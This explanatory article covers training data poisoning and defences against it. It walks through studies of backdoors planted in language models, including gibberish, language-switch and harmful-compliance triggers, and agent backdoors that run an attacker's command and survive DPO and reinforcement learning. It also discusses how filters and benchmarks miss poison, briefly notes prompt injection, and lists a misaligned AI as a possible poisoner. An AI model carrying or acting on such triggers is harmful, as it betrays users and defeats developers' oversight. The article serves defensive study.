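# Training data poisoning, and what output restraint and cross-validation can do against it

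## Training data poisoning and where a defence can act

Training data poisoning is deliberately adding, changing or removing training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Developers of a modern spam filter or chatbot collect examples instead of writing out rules, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers fit those examples well. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the model's behaviour without touching the program. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generates signatures for computer worms.

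### One flipped label

In a simple example, a spam filter looks only at the number of links in an email. Its training set has three legitimate emails, with 1, 2 and 3 links, and three spam emails, with 7, 8 and 12. A very simple training procedure averages each group, which gives 2 and 9, and puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5.5 links. The filter then classifies a new email with six links as spam.

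Now an attacker changes one label, so that the spam email with 7 links enters the training set as legitimate. The averages become 3.25 and 10, and the boundary moves to 6.625, so the new email with 6 links gets through. The attacker did not alter any email with 6 links or change how the averaging works. The relabelled email is a poisoned sample, meaning a training example (an email, image or document) that the attacker has added or altered.

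Large models differ from this example mainly in scale. A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. At each step, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a measure of error, and a poisoned sample shifts them much as the flipped label shifted the averages. The practical difference is that a large model has billions of parameters, so nobody can identify the effect by inspecting them by hand.

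### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is general degradation, which means making the model wrong so often that people stop using it. An attacker can do this by flipping training labels at random. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on chosen inputs, such as always sending one company's invoices to the spam folder, while the model otherwise works normally. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or pattern. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning because the error depends on a feature of the input.

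The toy filter can show how a backdoor stays hidden. Suppose it also checks for one odd word that ordinary mail never contains, and computes the score

links − 5.5 + *w* × word,

where "word" is 1 if the odd word is present and 0 if it is absent. A score above zero means spam. Training chooses *w* (the 5.5 stays fixed here for simplicity). The attacker adds a few emails that have 12 links and the odd word, with the label "legitimate". To fit them, 12 − 5.5 + *w* has to fall below zero, so training pushes *w* below −6.5. Ordinary mail has a zero in that place and its score does not move at all. A spammer who knows the word can send anything with up to 12 links.

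Two measurements help distinguish these effects. Clean accuracy is how well a model performs on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured both on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images. Mislabelling 20 per cent of the digits cut the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from about 90 to 83 per cent. For the backdoor, they stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square into the corner of 20 per cent of the training images and relabelled those images as zeros. Clean accuracy stayed at 89.8 per cent, but the model classified 98.8 per cent of the other digits as zeros when they carried the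 square. The attack success rate was between 96.7 and 100 per cent across all the models and poisoning rates they tried.

This is a small study with classical models, a single random seed and a visible trigger, so its exact figures should not be applied to language models. The useful result is the pattern that a test on ordinary inputs reveals general degradation but can miss a backdoor completely.

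### Who the attacker may be

An outsider can attack pretraining by publishing on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under someone else's article would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment systems on 3.4 per cent. They then planted comments in stored copies of such pages. Of these comments, 71.9 per cent survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the survivors passed the filters developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate of about 0.13 per cent.

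At 0.13 per cent, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, the number an earlier experiment had found sufficient for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider this within the reach of automated commenting. Their estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances, because it comes from simulation (they posted nothing on live sites) and its first factor counts any page with a comment system, whether or not a moderator would have let the comment stand. The same method also showed that text placed in automated advertisements does not reach the training set, because the crawler's plain text does not contain it.

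Fewer people can poison fine-tuning data than pretraining data, but those who can are able to target the model's behaviour more precisely. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on the later stages of training assume access that ordinary web users do not have. Contractors and volunteers who write fine-tuning examples do have it. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations commonly collect these examples through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and find them hard to vet, and poison at this stage acts directly on the model's safety behaviour.

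An insider may be able to add data that appears in no record. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, considers a company employee, a foreign power with advanced hacking skills and a misaligned AI system as possible attackers, alone or together. It focuses on the threat of a model with a secret loyalty to some person or group. According to the note, the catastrophic version of this threat would involve future systems much more capable than those of January 2026. The main precaution it proposes is a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training.

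The documented cases so far are more modest, and outsiders carried them out. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to retrain Google's Gmail spam filter; and altered ransomware samples that attackers submitted to the VirusTotal malware service so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from the input they received after release. A model that its developers train once and then freeze cannot be poisoned this way, although its next version might be.

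Poisoning is easy to confuse with prompt injection, which acts only when the model is in use. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email that a model later reads while doing someone's task. The command doesn't change the model, and its influence ends once the text is out of the input. A poisoned sample changes the model during training, so the effect remains even if the attacker deletes the original page, perhaps until the developer retrains the model from scratch. The same comment on a website can serve either purpose, depending on whether a model reads it during training or while in use. Backdoors share some features of both, since the attacker has to influence the training data first and then get the trigger into an input. "Poisoning" can also mean planting false documents in a database that a model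 consults while answering, but this leaves the training data unchanged and belongs with prompt injection.

### Three places for a defence

A defender can act on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the output.

The natural first defence is to clean the data. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the data to have any influence, so a defender can look for outliers and remove them. This catches clumsy attacks, but not the one that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote terse answers to everyday requests, and they discarded every answer in which a filter found any trace of the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to name the target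 as their favourite. None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped this, including one that paraphrased every answer and one that gave the checking model a full description of the attack. The main experiments used datasets in which every sample was poisoned, and the effect weakened as that share fell, so someone who can only post text on the web could hardly reproduce them. The attack is more realistic for a supplier of fine-tuning data, which is a good reason not to rely on data-level defences alone.

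Defences that act during training try to limit how much any one sample can influence the model. They can ignore the examples that fit worst, or train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Some of these methods come with a certificate, a proof that a given prediction cannot change unless an attacker poisons more than a stated number of training samples.

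The toy filter can be certified by hand because an attacker has only six labels to flip. Flipping each in turn gives boundaries between 4.5 and 6.625, so no single flip can change how the filter classifies an email with four or fewer links, or with seven or more. Emails with five or six links have no such guarantee. This proof covers only single label flips. An attacker who can also rewrite an email can give the 12-link spam 1,200 links, which moves the boundary to 203.5 and lets nearly all spam through.

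These methods require control of the training, which a hospital or bank that buys a finished model doesn't have. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, group defences by whether they act before, during or after training. The last group includes searching a finished model for backdoors and repairing it, which usually requires access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A buyer may have neither, but can still decide what the model's outputs are allowed to do.

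Output restraint is any rule that limits which of a model's outputs take effect. The term covers methods that researchers more often call guardrails, output filtering or selective prediction, and tend to treat as separate subjects. These methods all leave the poison in place and try to contain its consequences. Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise designers to treat models as untrusted components of a larger system.

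Restraint takes three forms:

- Fixed limits are bounds that a designer sets in advance. A heating controller might never let the water pass 60 degrees, whatever temperature the model requests.
- Screening means checking a finished output and blocking or flagging it if it fails the check. The checker may be a list of forbidden commands, a database or another model.
- Abstention means giving no answer when a stated condition for answering is not met. The case then usually goes to a person.

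Fixed limits and abstention suit different problems. A fixed limit doesn't help the spam filter, because "spam" and "legitimate" are both permitted answers and the attacker only wants the filter to give the wrong one. Abstention fits better. The filter could send every email with five or six links to a human reader, since one flipped label can change its verdict on those emails.

When a model abstains on uncertain cases, people have to spend time reviewing them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that hands uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 deliberate attempts at deception, or about 45 other pages to inspect for every attack. Those attempts manipulated the pages and not the training data, but abstaining as a defence against poisoning creates the same kind of review work.

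### Two meanings of cross-validation

In statistics, cross-validation means testing a model on data kept out of its training. The simplest version is a single held-out test. Ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation divides the data into *k* parts and tests on each in turn. With *k* = 5, the statistician trains five times, each time on four fifths of the examples, and tests on the remaining fifth. This works well for detecting models that have merely memorised their examples, but it has two weaknesses against poisoning. If the attacker reached the whole collection before it was divided, the test part is poisoned too. A clean test part contains no trigger to activate a backdoor, which is why the backdoored classifiers of Khan and Abusaqer appeared normal in testing.

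The other meaning, cross-validation of outputs, is comparing a model's output with that of separately trained models before relying on it. Three spam filters trained on different mailboxes would probably disagree about the email with six links if an attacker had reached only one of the mailboxes. A defender can also make a finer comparison than counting verdicts, by using a second model, called a reference model, to calculate how probable the suspect model's words are. Either comparison yields only a warning, so the defender also needs a rule for acting on it. Often that rule is to abstain, so in practice comparison and output restraint overlap.

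Models trained separately can still make the same errors. If the same mislabelled email is in all three mailboxes, all three boundaries shift the same way and the filters may agree on the wrong answer. This is a shared fault, an error that several compared models make because of a common cause, such as the same false source. Vassilev and colleagues give a related warning that a language model used to screen another's output may fail when the model it monitors does.

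The value of each of these defences depends on what the defender must assume, what harm the defence limits, and what resources it requires. A held-out test relies on clean test data. It limits the risk of releasing a model with a general loss of accuracy, but the test examples must be withheld from training. Comparing outputs relies on at least some of the models having escaped the poison. It limits the damage from errors the models do not share, but the defender must train and run several models instead of one.

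## 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training text

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could get altered examples into the datasets that developers were using. They found two weaknesses, one in image collections and one in copies of Wikipedia.

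### How outsiders could reach web data

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who trains on one downloads the images afresh. The images at those addresses can change after the list is made. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can register it and put a different picture under the old caption. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71 per cent of the images were on lapsed domains. Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01 per cent of the collection, or roughly 40,000 images, would have cost $60.

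The researchers bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded from them, and served no images. They logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To measure the possible effect, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and used the copy to train a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60 per cent of the time.

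Volunteer editors usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia made these snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time a false edit to be live when its page was copied. The edit would then stay in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removed it from the site. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. Smaller editions were often more exposed, with a median of 8.2 per cent across the 35 other languages they examined.

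Dataset maintainers have since added a partial defence. Six of the image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so a downloader can reject anything that differs from the original. This check also rejects many harmless images, because website owners resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. In one collection from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while editors look for bad edits. They calculated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither hashes nor delays work for a general archive such as Common Crawl, which has no trusted originals for comparison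 and no editors checking for changes.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. Open attempts to influence training data have since appeared. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) documents material from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking visitors to its website to spread corrupted data and help get it into AI training sets. According to Red Hot Cyber, the campaign's participants have given up on regulation and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI development. The campaign's effect on any model is unknown.

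### The experiment with 72 models

An attacker who can place text on the web gains little from it if the attack requires an enormous amount of text. Researchers used to express the necessary amount as a percentage of the training data, and one influential experiment used 0.1 per cent. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attacks needed a fixed percentage of the training data, the size of their datasets would give developers of large models some protection.

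Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal". Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether the amount of clean data mattered when model size stayed the same. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens each.

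Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the finished model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because someone could put the trigger on a website to make the model useless for reading it. Souly and colleagues chose this attack mainly because they could measure its effect during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would have been harder to study, because the model has to be taught to refuse such requests before anyone can test whether the trigger overrides the refusal.

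Their measure of gibberish was perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually occur have the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the perplexity of the text is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, because the probabilities multiply to 1/64, the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded.

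With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes ended far above that mark. The increases in the table are approximate values from the chart in Anthropic's own account of the study, which it ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
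| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model showed the weakest effect, although the poisoned share of its training text was about 20 times that of the largest model. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four models were almost identical. Souly and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models did not much change how many poisoned documents they had processed when the backdoor appeared.

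The attack failed with 100 documents at every model size, and Anthropic's curves suggest that 100 was just short of what the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models needed. Their perplexity after the trigger stayed low until they had trained on somewhere between 100 and 150 poisoned documents, and then climbed steeply. So 250 is not a minimum, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, and the threshold for the larger models may well be closer to 100.

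### Count or percentage

The toy spam filter may help explain why extra clean data did so little. Only emails containing the odd word affected its weight *w*, so a million more ordinary emails would not have pushed *w* back up. A language model is less tidy, but the made-up tag hardly ever occurs in normal text, so adding more normal text provides little that contradicts the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution.

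Gibberish is a crude effect, so the researchers repeated the test with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had about the same attack success rate, regardless of the share.

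Training processes examples in groups called batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one. When many poisoned samples fell into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters as well as the number of samples. This would seldom affect a real attack through the web, where a few hundred documents would be scattered over the whole training run.

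Some of these tests also used far more than 250 samples. In one, Souly and colleagues took saved copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through its training, from the halfway point and from just before the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, or about 4,100 samples. The amount of clean text each copy had already processed made no difference, which supports the main finding. But packing poison so densely is inefficient, and the figure of 250 applies to one backdoor and one way of training.

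Ordinary testing would not have revealed the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" to mean only the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model does not switch language, and it stayed close to 100 per cent. Some phrases that resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor just after poisoning, but this mostly stopped after a little more clean training, so a tester guessing at triggers would have become less likely to find the backdoor with a similar phrase. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

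The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. A formula they fitted to the results gives

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned samples. As *b* grows, 0.86^*b* shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 0.86. For the success rate to stay the same when the dataset grows, the product of 0.86^*b* and the logarithm of *n* has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies the logarithm by 5/3, and about 3.4 additional poisoned samples are enough to cancel that. So a hundred times as much data costs the attacker three or four extra samples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well, and the calculation is only good for a sense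 of scale.

Benchmarks did not expose the poison here either. Fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's scores, but it lowered them further when the data was clean, so a developer who noticed the drop would have had no reason to suspect an attack. On a set of easy science questions, the original model got 95 per cent right, the model fine-tuned with poison 75 per cent and the one fine-tuned without it 50 per cent.

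The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The developer's choice of learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20.

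*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) suggests a further disadvantage for large models. Its experiment used adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion. The comparison rests on few runs, but it fits the idea that larger models learn more from each example.

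Some attacks do depend on the percentage of poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned models to favour a chosen target. According to *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an online account of that attack, 2,000 poisoned samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked just as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. This is probably because the poison has no rare trigger and instead shifts the model's general attitude, which every clean example can pull back towards normal. The finding that the number of documents needed is nearly constant therefore seems safest for backdoors with an unusual trigger, and it would be a mistake to extend it to all poisoning. Where it does hold, a defence that trains separate models on separate parts of the data must handle a few hundred poisoned documents that may each land in a different part.

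Anthropic adds, however, that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting their text into the training set at all, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The number of poisoned documents needed matters most to an attacker who has many small chances to insert text, such as the automated commenter that Graf and colleagues considered.

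### Survival through later training

Developers would not release any of the 72 models straight after pretraining. They would first put it through several more stages, together called post-training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and perhaps operate other software. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They list this among the main open questions, along with whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned documents.

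Further training on clean data did weaken the backdoor. When the researchers continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, in a way they could not explain. The decline went further in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to almost nothing if all the poison came first. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that the evidence that clean training helps was preliminary.

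A small test of alignment training had a larger effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for training a model to behave well when asked to misbehave. The attack success rate fell below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 such examples, and close to zero for Pythia after 2,000. This is encouraging, but the examples trained the model against the same behaviour the poison had planted. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists would need luck to choose the right kind of example.

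Two experiments from 2026 came to opposite results. In the first, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They poisoned 90 of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught refusal (2 per cent), and the attack success rate on prompts with the trigger rose above 90 per cent. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. DPO with clean pairs deactivated the backdoor.

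*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that survived later training on clean data. The study used agents, which are language models whose output a computer carries out as commands. The backdoor was meant to make them run a command of the attacker's choosing when a prompt contained a trigger. The study pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1 per cent. It then trained them on clean data in three stages, starting with fine-tuning on examples, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks correctly. The attack success rate for the largest model was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. On test prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced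 the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. Their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of a clean model.

The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. An average success rate of 8 per cent per try could be enough to reach 92.7 per cent on this measure. They argue that it is the right measure for an agent, since many users will run into the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The 92.7 per cent rate is for a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's own requests. The final rate was 10.5 per cent for a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

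The researchers also used much more poison than the earlier study did. Their 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. They also tried 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents. The largest model's success rate was still above zero at that level, though this may not mean much on a measure that allows 32 tries. Since all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, the experiment cannot show whether the amount of poison or its percentage of the training text mattered more. Vulnerability did increase with model size. At 0.1 per cent, the final success rates for the natural trigger were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent from the smallest model to the largest.

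Both sets of researchers used the same public collection of preferences about harmless answers for DPO. This training removed a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers, but not one that made it run a command. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the amount of poison and the stage at which it entered. The simplest reading is still that later training removes planted behaviour when it happens to train against that behaviour, as the alignment test with German questions did. Safety training covers the misbehaviour that developers expect, but an attacker can choose another kind.

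### What filters catch

One defense is to find the poisoned documents before training starts. The gibberish documents would probably have been easy to find, since text-quality filters screen for pages that break off into random tokens. Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, so it never went through a filter. But poisoned documents can also look normal, as in the agent experiment, where the more effective ones read like ordinary technical writing.

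Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, measured how well existing filters detect poisoned samples that resemble the benign data around them. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public, and one contributor adds samples that make the model more likely to repeat other people's questions. They mixed 100 of these samples with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset, then tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety.

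Filters of this kind can fail by missing poison or by flagging harmless samples. Recall is the share of the poisoned samples that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned. The F1 score combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and is 1 for a perfect filter. The best filter in the test had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. In round numbers, it caught 38 poisoned samples, flagged 65 harmless ones and left about 60 poisoned samples in the data. Most of the other configurations caught nothing. One program did reach a recall of 0.4, but with a precision of 0.02, which is no better than picking samples at random from a dataset that is 2 per cent poison. The language model that acted as judge had an F1 of 0.024.

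The 60 samples that remained could still do harm. In a separate run on the same dataset, Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 poisoned samples were enough to make one model reproduce 8.84 per cent of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38 per cent without poison. The test also favoured the three programs that look for unusual text, because Furukawa and Oprea set them to flag 2 per cent of the data, the known poisoned share, which a real developer would not know. On the other hand, their poison was meant to leak data, and a backdoor with a rare trigger might be easier to spot. The exact scores can't be assumed to hold for other attacks, but 11 data-level defences also failed against Draganov and colleagues' attack, which suggests that the difficulty is general.

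Filtering still makes an attack harder, and because the number of documents needed is fixed, the extra work can be calculated. If 250 poisoned documents have to get through and a filter catches a share *r* of those submitted, the attacker has to supply 250 / (1 − *r*). At a recall of 0.388 that is about 410 documents, at 0.9 it is 2,500 and at 0.99 it is 25,000. For the automated commenter, a new filter that caught 90 per cent of what existing filters let through would raise the number of pages to try from roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. That is a real obstacle to someone posting comments, but not to a contractor who can add thousands of fine-tuning examples in the normal course of work. Mavroudis told Fortune that companies should treat training data as manufacturers treat their supply chains, checking more closely where it comes from, filtering it more strictly and testing the finished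 model more.

A developer would also learn very little from a pretraining data filter about whether an attack had taken place. If documents average 1,680 tokens, the training set of the 13-billion-parameter model holds about 155 million of them, and 250 poisoned documents are one in 620,000. A filter that wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of clean documents would flag about 155,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer could discard all the flagged documents with little loss, but there would be far too many for people to read, so the developer would not find out what the trigger was or whether enough poisoned documents had passed the filter to plant a backdoor.

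## Fixed limits on the output of a poisoned dosing model

Since filters miss some poisoned data, a defender may have to assume that the model is already corrupted and limit the harm its answers can do. The simplest way is to set a fixed limit on the output, which works best when the output is a number. Researchers have studied poisoning in models that predict drug doses, where a wrong dose could injure a patient.

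### Poisoned warfarin doses

Warfarin is a blood thinner. Too much causes bleeding, too little allows clots to form, and the right dose varies widely between patients. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* reports a mean dose of 32 mg a week, with a standard deviation of 17 mg, among 4,798 patients in an international dataset.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues poisoned models that predict a patient's dose from demographic details, genes and other medicines. The models used linear regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights to make the average squared error small. Squaring the errors helps an attacker because a record that is 40 mg off counts 16 times as much as one that is 10 mg off.

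The researchers took 1,400 patient records and used a third of them for training. They then added poisoned records, which made up 4 to 20 per cent of the enlarged training set. Each began as a copy of a real record with the dose moved to the opposite end of the range, so that a patient on a low dose appeared to take the highest. A program then adjusted the dose and the other details step by step to increase the model's error. Every value stayed within the range of the real data, so a check for impossible doses would not have caught them. The attacker in the main test knew the training data, but the attack worked at least as well on the warfarin models when the researchers built the poison from a different sample of patients.

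LASSO is a version of linear regression that penalises large weights. With 20 per cent poison, the doses it predicted changed by at least 93 per cent for three quarters of patients, at least 139 per cent for half and at least 359 per cent for a tenth. Some of these figures are described as averages in the paper's text, but the table they come from lists quantiles. With 8 per cent poison, the predicted doses still changed by at least 75 per cent for half the patients.

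A dose can't fall by more than 100 per cent without becoming negative, so the largest changes must be either gross overdoses or negative doses, which linear regression can produce. A negative dose is obviously wrong, but an overdose may not be, because the same amount can be normal for another patient. For example, 60 mg is a normal dose for some patients but about 360 per cent too high for one who needs 13 mg.

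Later work did measurable harm with much less poison. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added poisoned data equal to 2 per cent of the warfarin data, without knowing which model would train on it. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, so one of them could have added roughly that much alone. Across seven kinds of model, the median of the average errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20 per cent of the correct one fell by about a fifth.

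Jagielski and colleagues proposed cleaning the data with a method called TRIM, which trains a model, keeps the records that fit it best, retrains on those and repeats until the selection stops changing. TRIM kept the error within 1 per cent of an unpoisoned model's, but the defender has to specify how many records are poisoned. Müller and colleagues added a way to estimate that number, which brought the median error on the warfarin data back to 8.51.

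Neither method was originally tested against the kind of attacker described in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), who tries to avoid detection by placing the poison close to the genuine data. This weakens each poisoned record but makes it harder to find. In an illustration with artificial data, TRIM discarded several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. On real data about loans, housing, heart disease and energy use, most of the defences tested against the stealthiest attack left the model less accurate than no defence at all. The paper's own method did better, mainly when poison exceeded 20 to 30 per cent of the data. Unlike a fixed limit, all these methods depend on telling good records from bad, or at least on reducing the influence of the bad ones.

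### The bound on the error

The designer chooses a lowest permitted output *L* and a highest permitted output *U*. If the model's answer is below *L*, the system replaces it with *L*, and if the answer is above *U*, the system replaces it with *U*. For a model answer *m*, the dose that takes effect is

min(*U*, max(*L*, *m*)).

Suppose the correct dose *y* lies between *L* and *U*. The limits keep the dose that takes effect in the same range, so it can be too high by at most *U* − *y* or too low by at most *y* − *L*. The error is therefore never more than the larger of these two differences. The limits also never make an answer worse for such a patient, because lowering a dose from above *U* to *U* brings it closer to *y*.

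This bound does not depend on how the model was trained, so it holds for any amount of poison, even when a trigger activates a backdoor. By contrast, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the median of several models to certify how far a prediction can move, but only for a stated amount of poison.

An invented example shows how much the bound can reduce an error. A clinic treats 35 mg a week as the usual dose and allows outputs up to a quarter above or below it, so *L* is 26.25 mg and *U* is 43.75 mg. A patient needs 35 mg, but the poisoned model outputs 84 mg. That is 140 per cent too much, close to the median change in the LASSO experiment. The system gives 43.75 mg instead, which reduces the error from 49 mg to 8.75 mg. The dose is still 25 per cent too high, outside the 20 per cent that Müller and colleagues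 count as acceptable, but 8.75 mg is about the average error of their unpoisoned models.

If a patient needs 60 mg, the correct dose is above *U*, so the bound does not apply. Even if the model is unpoisoned and outputs 60 mg, the limit would cut the dose to 43.75 mg. The patient would receive 16.25 mg too little and be at greater risk of clots.

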